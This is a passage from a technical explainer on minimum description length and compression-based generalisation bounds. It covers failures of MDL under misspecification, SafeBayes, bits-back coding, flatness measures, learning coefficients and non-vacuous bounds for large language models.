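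No fixed λ removes the excess. The excess disappears if λ grows without limit as the sample grows, but more slowly than m/log m. A λ proportional to √m gives nearly the best guaranteed rate and corresponds roughly to minimising the Occam bound. If λ instead shrinks to zero, the limiting error can be arbitrarily close to 1, because long names then carry almost no penalty and some classifier that is nearly always wrong will eventually fit the sample by chance. If λ stays above 10m, the rule may choose the classifier with the shortest name regardless of the data.

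These are worst cases over all possible codes and data sources. If all we know is that a predictor with a short description has an error of 0.10, we cannot guarantee an error below 0.278 for ordinary MDL. These results don't show how often a code in actual use comes near that figure. The worst case requires a huge number of bad classifiers whose mistakes are almost independent and whose codewords are barely longer than their positions in the list require. But the hypotheses people use tend to make similar mistakes. For many particular codes, the excess error is known to be bounded, or even zero, when λ is 0.

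The noise in these constructions also violates the model's assumptions. If each label differs from a listed predictor's output with the same probability on every input, the error of ordinary MDL converges to the best error, L*, for any fixed code. But no single sample size is large enough for all codes. If the code can change with the sample size, the limiting error can exceed L*, though it is never more than 2L*(1 − L*), which is 0.18 when L* is 0.10.

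### Regression with points that fit too well

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found the same kind of failure in a much more ordinary task. They fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 50 to simulated data, using a Bayesian mixture that assumed Gaussian noise with the same variance at every x. On average, half the points had x drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and y drawn from Gaussian noise around zero. The rest were all at (0, 0).

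With 100 observations, the averaged curve overfitted enough to predict badly, even though the extra points lie exactly on the best candidate, the constant zero. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out those points, the same method worked well. They got similar results in their main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of powers of x. In those experiments, the mixture put most of its weight on larger and larger models as the sample grew.

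The assumption of equal noise again causes the problem. No single candidate can describe data that are exact at x = 0 and noisy elsewhere. A mixture can come close by combining many curves, each with a small noise spread, that all pass through zero at x = 0 and differ elsewhere. Its forecast is narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere. If the forecast at x = 0 has a tenth of the spread of the real noise, the mixture saves 2.8 bits on each point there compared with the best single candidate. Complex curves vary more, so they work better in such a mixture, although each one predicts y worse than the constant does.

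The mixture has a lower log loss than the best distribution in the model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. This gives a short code, but the squared error of the predicted curve gets worse, even though for any single candidate it would fall along with the log loss. In this experiment, then, good compression does not give the kind of good prediction that users of regression normally want. The data are artificial, and Grünwald and van Ommen note that whether real data cause similar trouble needs further study.

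### Raising likelihoods to a power

Their repair is to weight each hypothesis by

w(θ) · p(D | θ)^η,

with a power η below one. At η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and at η = 0 the data have no influence. Taking minus the logarithm and dividing by η gives −log2 p(D | θ) plus the code length of θ divided by η, so 1/η has the same role as λ. In the polynomial example, their method chose η of about 0.4, which charges 2.5 bits for every bit of the hypothesis, and its predictions were good.

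Raising the likelihood ratio to a power below one can restore the inequality that protects the best hypothesis. If r is the distribution for classifier 0 with a 10% error rate, and q is the distribution for one of the bad classifiers with an error rate of zero, the expected value of q/r is 1.6 per example, or 1.6^m over m examples. The expected value of (q/r)^0.4 is only 0.95 per example, so q beats r by K bits with probability at most 2^(−0.4K). Using 2.5 times as many bits to describe q makes up for the weaker bound.

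The right power depends on the unknown source, so the user has to learn it from the data. Bayes's rule does not work for this, because a mixture that compresses too well shows no sign of a problem. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, builds on Dawid's prequential approach. One version scores predictions by the average loss of the individual hypotheses instead of the loss of their averaged forecast. These two losses differ most when the weight is spread over hypotheses that disagree. Hypercompression can occur in that case, and SafeBayes responds by selecting a small power. It did hardly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct.

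AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems in these experiments. In one setting, a single large model with known noise, cross-validation on squared error came close to SafeBayes, but cross-validation on log loss failed. A user who cares about squared error should therefore measure squared error when tuning the penalty.

Statisticians have not settled on one way to choose the power. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews several methods. Some are designed so that a 95% interval contains the best parameter value in about 95% of repeated experiments, while others match a measure of information or the results of resampling the data. No single power can generally correct the uncertainty about all parameters at once. Jewson also describes methods that replace log loss. One reason to replace it is that it goes to infinity as the forecast probability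 of an outcome goes to zero, so a single outlier can greatly change which distribution in the model counts as best.

### The shortest program that fits noisy labels

When λ is close to zero, the rule selects the shortest hypothesis that fits the training data perfectly. This can fail badly if the code is poorly chosen. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) studied the case where the code is a general-purpose programming language, so the rule selects the shortest program that reproduces every training label.

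Suppose a short program predicts the true labels, and noise has reversed 10% of them at random. A sample of 10,000 examples then has about 1,000 exceptions. One program that fits the sample runs the short program and reverses its output for any input on a list of exceptions. If 30 bits are enough to identify an input, the list takes about 30,000 bits. New inputs are almost never on the list, so the error on new data stays at 0.10.

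A much shorter program exists, because it only has to be right on the 10,000 training inputs and can do anything elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. Imagine a function that decides separately for each possible input, with probability 0.1, whether to reverse the short program's prediction.
2. Such a function reverses exactly the right 1,000 training labels, and no others, with probability 2^(−mH(0.1)), or about 2^(−4690).
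3. In a numbered collection of somewhat more than 2^4690 such functions, we can therefore expect at least one to fit the sample. Its number takes about 4,690 bits.
4. The program does not need to store the collection. Manoj and Srebro prove that a collection exists which works for every possible sample of the given size, and a short program can find the first one by trying all of them in order.

On a new input, the chosen function reverses the prediction with probability 0.1, independently of whether noise has reversed the label. The prediction is wrong if exactly one of the two has been reversed, so the error rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The longer program, with its list of exceptions, would have been right more often.

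The shortest program may be a different one, but Manoj and Srebro prove that it has the same error in large samples, 2L*(1 − L*). Any program that fits the labels needs about mH(L*) bits to reproduce the noise. The shortest program is hardly longer than that, so it has almost no bits left to distinguish training inputs from new ones. It must therefore depart from the true rule on about 10% of new inputs, the same rate as in the sample.

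The random-noise example shows why total length can be too weak a penalty on complexity. An ordinary two-part message could state the short program and then mark the 1,000 mistakes, which takes about 4,684 bits. The program that reverses predictions takes only slightly more, but its error is 0.18 instead of 0.10. This is because the two-part message encodes the noise with the data, where it has no effect on new predictions, while the other program includes it in the hypothesis and applies it to every new input. A λ above 1 separates the two clearly, because it multiplies the bits describing the noise only when they are in the hypothesis.

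If the noise may depend on the input, Manoj and Srebro prove only that the limiting error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), or 0.278 for L* = 0.10. They leave open whether it can exceed 0.18. The results require that the same input never appears with two different labels. Nobody could use the rule in practice, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general, and the program constructed in the proof would take far too long to run.

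### The smallest network that fits noisy labels

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for neural networks. The networks have connection weights of 0 or 1, so the number of weights is roughly a description length in bits. A small "teacher" network produces the labels, and noise then flips some of them. Among networks of a fixed depth that fit the noisy labels exactly, the one with the fewest weights has an error close to 2L*(1 − L*) if the noise is independent of the input. For other noise, the error is at most about 1 − 2^(−H(L*)).

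The proof constructs a network in two parts, one that copies the teacher and one that reproduces the reversed labels using about mH(L*) weights. Unlike the program that searches through whole collections of functions, this network is of ordinary size and computes its answers quickly. The sample must be large compared with the teacher and with the square of the number of inputs, but small enough that repeated inputs are rare. For 100 random input bits, it must be far smaller than 2^50, or about 10^15 examples.

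Harel and colleagues also considered a network drawn at random from all the weight settings that fit the labels. Such a network can have many more weights than there are examples, and its error is still close to 2L*(1 − L*), provided that it has far fewer neurons than examples. Most of its weights can take any value without spoiling the fit, so they add little to the description length. A PAC-Bayes bound improves for the same reason when many hypotheses fit equally well.

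The theorems require at least 16 layers, and they weaken quickly as the weights become more precise. If each weight can take 16 values, the bound for 10% noise of any kind is 0.73, which is worse than guessing. The theorems also don't cover ordinary training, which neither searches for the smallest network nor draws one at random.

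## How can the description length of a neural network be measured?

Most neural networks store each weight as a 32-bit number. In the most direct two-part code, the sender transmits these numbers and then encodes the data using the network's predictions. A network with a million weights then takes 32 million bits. Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, takes only 166,000 bits without any model. By this count, the network makes the description almost 200 times longer, yet networks with even more weights classify over 90% of new photographs correctly.

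Counting 32 bits for every weight overstates the description length because many different weight settings compute the same function. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 256 units can be ordered in about 2^1684 ways, so a code that specifies the order wastes about 1,684 bits. Much more waste comes from using 32 bits for weights that need far fewer because they could change considerably without affecting the predictions.

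### Noisy weights and bits back

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed a code that states each weight only as precisely as necessary. The sender and receiver both have the inputs and agree on the layout of the network, so the message contains only the weights and the corrections to the network's outputs. If the sender encodes every weight to the same precision using a Gaussian distribution of fixed spread, the number of bits needed for a weight grows with its square. Minimising the total message length then amounts to weight decay, a standard technique that penalises the sum of squared weights. Hinton and van Camp regarded this fixed-precision method as crude MDL because it ignores how precisely each weight has to be stated.

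In their code, each weight has a distribution Q, whose mean and spread are both adjusted during training. The two sides also agree on a distribution P for encoding weights. The message works as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a value w from Q, rounded to a very fine step t.
2. The sender transmits w with the code for P, which takes −log2 t − log2 P(w) bits.
3. The sender transmits the data with the help of the network that has the drawn weights.
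4. The receiver decodes the data, runs the same training algorithm and obtains Q. Knowing Q and w, the receiver can work out the random bits used in the draw, of which there were −log2 t − log2 Q(w).

The random bits can be part of some other message that the sender needed to transmit anyway, so we can subtract them from the cost. The step t cancels, and the average net cost of the weight is

KL(Q‖P) = expected value of log2(Q(w)/P(w)) when w comes from Q.

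This is the same quantity as in the PAC-Bayes bounds, measured in bits. If P has a standard deviation of 1 and Q has a mean of 0.5, the weight takes 2.8 bits to encode when the standard deviation of Q is 0.1, but only 0.6 bits when it is 0.5. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can have Q equal to P, and then it takes no bits. But noise in a weight that does affect the predictions increases the number of bits needed to encode the data, so training has to balance the bits used for the weights against the bits used for the data.

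This method, called bits-back coding, also removes the waste from the two-part code for ten coin tosses with eight heads. The sender draws θ from the eleven grid values, choosing each with probability proportional to the probability it gives the tosses. Naming the value takes 3.46 bits, and encoding the tosses takes 7.83 bits on average. The receiver recovers 2.20 random bits, so the net length is 9.09 bits, the same as for the mixture code with equal weights.

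The lengths match because Q was the posterior, the distribution that Bayes's rule gives given the data. For any other Q, the code is longer than the mixture code by KL(Q‖posterior). Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so users choose the best Q from a simple family, usually one in which all weights vary independently, and the result is called the variational code. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) points out that the negative of this code's length is the evidence lower bound, the usual objective of variational inference, so any variational inference method can estimate a code length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the coding idea to work by Wallace in 1990.

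Hinton and van Camp tried their method on a small peptide data set. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 examples to predict how effective each molecule was from 128 numbers describing it. On 420 other molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. The ratio was 0.967 without any penalty on the weights and 0.317 with the best weight decay.

To get this result, they counted only 5% of the weights' description length at first and raised this to 100% in stages. When they counted the full length from the start, the weights soon contained almost no information, and the network gave the same answer for every molecule. This useless network had the shortest total description of all the solutions they found. They called it "a serious embarrassment" either for MDL or for their way of describing weights. Their way of describing weights is plausibly at fault,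 because with only 105 examples, savings in describing the data can't easily offset the extra length of an inefficient code for the weights. A better code for the same weights might have reversed the ranking.

### Flat minima

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured precision without choosing a distribution P, an approach they developed further in 1997. Training looks for a minimum of the error, a weight setting that no small change improves. They considered a box around this setting in which every weight setting keeps the training error below some tolerance. If the box extends a distance Δ on either side of a weight, they counted −log2 Δ bits for that weight, then added up the bits for all weights. A minimum is flat if the box is large, and its weights then need few digits. The grid step in the two-part code followed the same logic.

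Their training method minimises the error plus a multiple of this bit count. In one test, networks learned to classify points from 200 noisy examples, and the lowest achievable error rate was 9.27%. Ten networks trained with the new method averaged 0.08 percentage points above this minimum, while ten trained in the ordinary way averaged 1.22 points above it.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, object that flatness depends on the scale of the weights. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit doubles its output, and halving the weights out of it cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, so its error on new data stays the same. But the distances Δ double for the incoming weights and halve for the outgoing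 ones. If the unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the bit count falls by 99, and repeating the step lowers it without limit.

Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the curvature in the sharpest direction arbitrarily large. If flatness means the volume of the whole connected region around a minimum where the error is nearly the same, every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers is infinitely flat.

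The objection applies to the bit count −log2 Δ because it leaves out part of the code. In the two-part code, a parameter took log2(R/s) bits, where R was its range and s the grid step. Changing the scale multiplies R and s by the same factor, so the code length stays the same, but −log2 Δ includes only the step. KL(Q‖P) also stays the same when Q and P are both rescaled. If P stays fixed while the weights grow, large weights eventually take many bits to encode, which prevents the code length from falling indefinitely. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) corrects for scale differently, by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Doubling a layer's weights divides its curvature by four and multiplies their squared size by four, so the product doesn't change.

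### Three kinds of code for image labels

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared codes on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The receiver already has the images, so the sender transmits only the labels and any information about the network that the code requires. The table gives lengths in thousands of bits and accuracy on test images.

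| Code | MNIST length | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR10 length | CIFAR10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, all labels equally likely | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, few adjustable directions | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
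| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part lengths include only the network, because the studies they come from did not always report how well it fitted the training labels. The compressed networks had been reduced to save storage, by methods such as deleting weights and rounding the rest. For the fourth row, training could move the weights only within a randomly chosen subspace, with 290 dimensions for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR10. The receiver can generate the subspace from a shared random seed, so the sender needs only 32 bits for each dimension. The short MNIST figure of 9.28 is misleading, because at 90% accuracy, identifying and correcting the wrong labels one by one would add about 47,000 bits.

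The variational figures are also uncertain because Blier and Ollivier's text and main table differ. The table has the values shown here, but the text gives 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR10. With either set of values, the prequential code is less than a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR10.

In the prequential code, the sender encodes the first few labels without a model, and both sides retrain the network on all the labels so far before each later block. The blocks roughly double in size, so each data set requires only 13 training runs. The two sides agree on a random seed in advance so that their networks are identical. The message contains no weights, so unnecessary digits in the weights don't make it longer. The code is short when the training method predicts new labels well from both small and large amounts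 of data, and on MNIST it averaged only 0.07 bits per label.

All three kinds of code have the same (k/2) log2 n penalty in regular models, so standard theory gave no reason to expect such a large difference. But neural networks violate the assumptions behind that result, and Blier and Ollivier did not use plain maximum likelihood at each step. They added safeguards against overfitting, such as randomly switching off units during training.

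Blier and Ollivier leave open why the variational code did so badly at the task it was designed for. The search for the best Q may have stopped too early, or the independent Gaussians may have been too simple to approximate the posterior well. Even the exact mixture code may be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the choice of P was the cause, since several alternatives gave similar results.

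Poor early predictions also lengthened the prequential code, as they had with the Markov chains for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. On CIFAR10, the best network predicted better than chance after 1,000 labels, but its total length did not fall below that of the plain list until 5,000. Letting the sender switch between networks part-way reduced the total from 45,300 bits to 34,600.

These lengths assume that the receiver already has the network's layout and the training program. One kilobyte of program is about 8,000 bits, twice the prequential length for MNIST. The lengths therefore allow comparisons between codes that share such a program, but they are not complete descriptions of the labels. The omission matters less as the number of labels grows, because the program's length stays fixed.

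Code length can also show when a network has only memorised its data. A large network trained in the ordinary way can reproduce completely random labels, but by the counting argument, no code can shorten most such labels. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random labels with the variational objective, the total code length settled at the length of the plain list of labels, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the total was much shorter, and the weights accounted for about half of it.

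A prequential message has no separate part for the network, but we can still estimate how much information the trained network contains by subtracting the code length of the labels under the final network from the prequential total. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area between the curve of prediction losses during learning and the final loss. For the ten coin tosses and the half-a-head rule, the prequential total is 9.26 bits and the code length under the final forecast is 7.25 bits, so the information learned is about 2 bits.

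### Volume and the learning coefficient

The penalty (k/2) log2 n fails for networks because it assumes that each parameter adds a direction in which the fit gets worse. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive a replacement from the volume of parameter settings that are nearly as good as the best one. They prove that a two-part code exists whose expected form of excess, compared with encoding the data under the true distribution, is

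λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Here λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The derivation has four steps:

1. For a tolerance ε, choose a finite list of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within ε of one on the list. The distance is the KL divergence, or the expected extra code length per observation.
2. Let V(ε) be the share of parameter space whose distributions lie within ε of a listed one. Give that distribution a codeword of about −log V(ε), so that distributions with many near-equivalent parameter settings get short codewords.
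3. Make ε proportional to 1/n. Rounding to the list then adds only a bounded amount to the code length of all n observations. A finer list would lengthen the codewords without a worthwhile saving on the data.
4. A theorem from geometry states that V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) when ε is small. Substituting 1/n for ε and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

In a regular model, the good parameter settings form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in each of k directions. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(k/2), which gives λ = k/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the usual penalty.

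A two-parameter example shows how redundancy changes this. The parameters a and b each range from −1 to 1, and the excess loss per observation takes one of three forms. For each form, the table shows the share of the square of possible values where the excess is at most one millionth, and the bits needed to specify that region.

| Excess loss | Share of the square | Bits | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
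| a² + b² | 0.0000008 | 20.3 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | 0.001 | 10.0 | ½ | 1 |
| a²b² | 0.0079 | 7.0 | ½ | 2 |

In the second case, b has no effect, so the code doesn't need to specify it. In the third case, the model predicts abx but the true answer is always zero. Either weight can take any value if the other is zero, so the good settings form a cross instead of a small disc. The model still has two parameters, but its description is 13 bits shorter than in the regular case.

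Unlike the box count, λ does not depend on the scale of the weights. A smooth, reversible change of scale multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, so it changes only the bounded term. The leading term of the generalisation error in Bayesian learning is λ/n. For regular models this is k/(2n), the same rate at which the excess loss of individual forecasts falls.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent, that some distribution in the model generated them, and that there are finitely many possible outcomes. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, the loss must be a sufficiently smooth function of them, and no outcome's probability may come too close to zero. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each block of training text as one observation, but acknowledge that this does not cover later stages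 of training or many of the abilities people use language models for.

They then tested whether the learning coefficient predicts how far a real network can be compressed. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. If rounding may raise the loss by at most ε, an informal version of the volume argument gives a requirement of about

(λ/d) log2(1/ε)

bits per weight for a network with d weights. The test used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each of several stages of training, Urdshals and colleagues found the coarsest rounding that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. They estimated λ separately by sampling weight settings near the trained one and measuring how much the loss rose.

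Networks with a higher estimated λ generally needed finer rounding. Straight lines fitted this relationship closely over selected stages of training, with R² values of at least 0.98. Compressing the networks by simplifying the weight matrices gave a less regular relationship, and adding noise of a fixed size to the weights gave an even less regular one.

The close fits are weaker evidence than they appear, because the estimated λ and the required precision both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily would show some correlation. The estimates are also implausibly small. They are only in the hundreds, so for the largest model the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas storing a weight with only two possible values takes one bit. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic and sensitive to the sampling settings. The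 experiment thus supports using λ to judge when during training a network is easier to compress, but not to measure its description length in bits. It did not test whether networks with a smaller λ have a smaller generalisation gap.

### Approaching the shortest program

All these codes can miss regularities in the weights. A network might follow a simple rule that a short program could express, but a code that treats the weights as independent adds bits for each one separately. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for a code without this limitation for transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

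Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if its shortest message exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This is a stronger requirement than small regret against a single model. Such a code must represent every computable way of predicting the labels, and the codeword for each must be close in length to the shortest program that computes it. No transformer of fixed size can meet this standard, because it has a limited number of layers and can read only a limited amount of text. They therefore consider a series of ever larger transformers and prove that their codes approach the standard.

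The proof sets most of the weights so that the transformer works as an interpreter for a general-purpose programming language. Extra inputs placed before the actual input contain the program. More layers allow the program to run for longer, and more inputs give it more space. The interpreter is the same for every program, so its description adds only a constant. A network that runs a program of |z| bits can therefore be described in about |z| bits, however many weights it has.

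That construction is not practical to train, so they also designed a variational code that standard training methods can optimise. It encodes each group of weights with a mixture of several Gaussians, so weights take fewer bits when they cluster around a few values. All layers share the same weights, so adding layers doesn't lengthen the description. Weights for unused program space can have Q equal to P, and by the bits-back argument they then add nothing to the description length. Shaw and colleagues prove that this code also approaches the standard.

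In practice, the guarantee's constant may be large compared with the data, and emulating a step-by-step computer makes poor use of a transformer's ability to do many calculations at once. The guarantee also applies only to the shortest description, which training may fail to find.

Shaw and colleagues tested this last point on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They compared networks trained from random weights with one whose starting weights were compiled from a hand-written program. All of them classified every training string correctly. With the new objective, the network trained from random weights needed 2.8 million bits for its weights and classified 60.4% of strings correctly in a test of generalisation to other lengths. The network that started from the program needed about 870 bits and classified all the test strings correctly. Ordinary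 training from random weights gave 56.4% accuracy on the same test.

The objective therefore strongly favoured the network that had the right rule, but the optimiser did not find that network. In a simpler experiment, where a small network had to copy its input, training from random weights again produced a solution with a much longer description than the hand-built one. The hand-built weights formed several tight clusters, while the mixture learned in training had collapsed into a single broad cluster.

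## Do shorter descriptions go with smaller test error in trained networks?

The Occam bound puts an upper limit on a network's error on new data. If the description uses 32 bits for every weight, the limit is usually vacuous, meaning that random guessing would satisfy it.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network by searching for the distribution over weights that minimised a PAC-Bayes bound (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). The network was small and classified MNIST digits with randomly drawn weights. Zhou and colleagues then used off-the-shelf compression methods to get a non-vacuous bound for MobileNet, an image classifier trained on more than 1.2 million photographs. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues tightened such bounds by restricting training to a low-dimensional subspace and rounding the coordinates (*Bound to Disagree*,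 2026). Compression-based bounds all apply to the compressed network, and the original may behave differently.

### Guarantees for language models

A language model forecasts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its log loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore mixed the model's forecast with a uniform one. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so the uniform forecast alone takes 15.62 bits per token. If the uniform forecast has a weight of 0.1, no token can take more than 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to any token.

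The tokens in a text also depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues counted whole documents as the independent examples. This left far fewer examples, so the description had to be extremely short. They trained a GPT-2-style network with 124 million weights but let training adjust only 5,000 to 200,000 numbers. These numbers determined "low-rank" changes to the weights, in which each matrix of changes was the product of two much smaller matrices. A shared random seed supplied everything else. The table compares this method with simpler ones, in bits per token.

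| What training could change | Guaranteed loss | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank changes within a random subspace | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| All weights | 70.76 | 4.35 |

Among the three compressed networks, those with better guarantees had smaller losses on held-out text. But the network with all its weights free predicted far better than any of them, even though its guarantee was vacuous. The network with the best guarantee often wrote ungrammatical sentences. Larger networks, with 354 to 849 million weights, had slightly better guarantees than the smallest one, but the improvement was at most 0.17 bits and did not grow steadily with size.

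*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an example. It compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever that text was, which is enough to prove an inequality much like Hoeffding's. Because the sample has 1.2 trillion tokens, a model's description can be billions of bits long and still give a meaningful bound. The table gives the results for Meta's LLaMA2 models, with each weight rounded to about two bits. Guessing at random gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

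| Weights (billions) | Description (billions of bits, approximate) | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 4.28 |
| 13 | 26 | 4.51 |
| 70 | 140 | 6.39 |

If the loss can range over about 18 bits, the description adds roughly 1.1 bits to the bound for the smallest model and 3.6 bits for the largest. Larger models generally fitted the text better, but not by enough to offset their longer descriptions.

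Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for Markov chains on a collection of 9 billion tokens, to see how much of a text's structure such a guarantee reflects. The best chain used one previous token and had a guaranteed loss of at most 10.5 bits. With two previous tokens, the bound rose to 15.3 bits because the chain has to store many more probabilities. For a compressed GPT-2, the bound was 9.0 bits with two previous tokens, 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024.

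These guarantees limit the expected loss if we kept each passage of the sample text and redrew only its next token, so they do not cover new documents. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many passages have several plausible continuations, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memorising the original ones. We also don't know which texts Meta used to train LLaMA2. If a model had never seen the sample, its average loss there would estimate its loss on redrawn tokens, and the bound would not need a description length.

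### Descriptions that don't grow with the number of weights

In the Occam bound, the penalty is proportional to the square root of the description length per example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound whose main term is proportional to the length itself, which is an improvement when there are few bits per token. Let c be the description length per token, in natural-logarithm units, and V the number of possible tokens. Apart from the loss caused by rounding the weights, their limit on the generalisation gap is about

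c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The last term comes from mixing in the uniform forecast.

Finzi and colleagues considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. In their example with three bits per weight, the limit on the gap is about 2.6 bits per token, and the training loss is about 2.9 bits. Since c depends only on the bits per weight and the tokens per weight, if both stay the same as models grow, the first and last terms cannot shrink, even if the real gap does.

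Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this limit with a code whose length does not depend directly on the number of weights. It describes a "student" network with the help of a "teacher" that trains on real data:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical students and a shared random seed. Both can therefore generate the same numbered list of texts from the student.
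2. The sender chooses a text from the list, using a rule that gives the chosen text the same distribution as text written by the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the number of that text. This takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution and P is the student's.
4. Both sides train their students on the chosen text and repeat the process.

A coin-toss example shows how this differs from prequential coding. Suppose the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.5. For a long series of tosses drawn from the teacher's distribution, the new code takes about 0.28 bits per toss and a prequential code takes 1 bit. Once the student's probability matches the teacher's, the new code takes almost nothing, but the prequential code still takes 0.72 bits per toss to record which side came up, even though a different sample from the same source would have trained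 the student about equally well.

Nobody could use this code to send a large network, because the number of texts the sender has to examine grows exponentially with KL(Q‖P). But the bound depends only on the length of the message, which Qiu and colleagues estimated by training the student on text drawn directly from the teacher.

They tested networks that predict one character at a time from 96 possible characters, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 6.58 bits per character. With 2 billion characters of training text, the guaranteed loss fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the number of weights rose from 1.7 million to 247 million. With 20 training characters per weight, the guaranteed gap for the largest network was 0.38 bits. The formula by Finzi and colleagues would give at least 1.7 bits for the same network at four bits per weight. Larger networks also had shorter descriptions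 at a fixed loss, so counting weights had given the wrong impression of how complexity changes with size.

The bound applies to the student, which never trains on real text, so it does not cover a network trained in the ordinary way. The code also never gets shorter during training, even if the student forgets something it learned earlier. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens several times, the bound was lowest after about one pass. They interpret its later rise as a prediction of gradual overfitting. But every additional step adds bits to the code, so the bound would eventually rise even if the loss on new data stayed constant.

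A held-out test set measures a network's error much better than any of these bounds. With 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error rate to at most 0.012 above the measured one, with 95% probability. Compression bounds are instead useful for showing how much of a network's good performance its short description can explain.

### Comparing many networks

A bound limits how large the error can be, but networks with shorter descriptions don't necessarily have smaller errors. Researchers test whether they do by training many networks and correlating measures of complexity with the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues did this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), with more than 10,000 networks and over 40 measures.

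Pooling different types of network can produce a misleading correlation. Suppose three shallow networks have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 3%, 2% and 1%, while three deep ones have complexities of 11, 12 and 13 and gaps of 13%, 12% and 11%. The correlation across all six is 0.95, but at either depth, more complex networks have smaller gaps. Depth affects both quantities, so the pooled correlation would mislead someone choosing between two networks of equal depth.

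Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one training setting. Dziugaite and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a good average over such comparisons can still hide failures. They tested whether each measure predicted generalisation under every change of setting, and found none that did so reliably.

Yang and colleagues found the strongest recent correlation for a description length using the prequential regret. This is the prequential code length of the training labels minus their code length under the final network. They trained 540 ResNets, a common type of deep image classifier, each on 15,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and divided the labels into 40 blocks. The first block had 100 labels, and each later block increased the number of labels seen so far by about 14%.

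The table shows how the regret and some alternative measures correlate with the generalisation gap. The alternative measures estimate how much information the weights or the activations (the outputs of the network's layers) contain about the data. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rank order.

| Measure | Pearson, gap in loss | Pearson, gap in error rate | Spearman, gap in loss | Spearman, gap in error rate |
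|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
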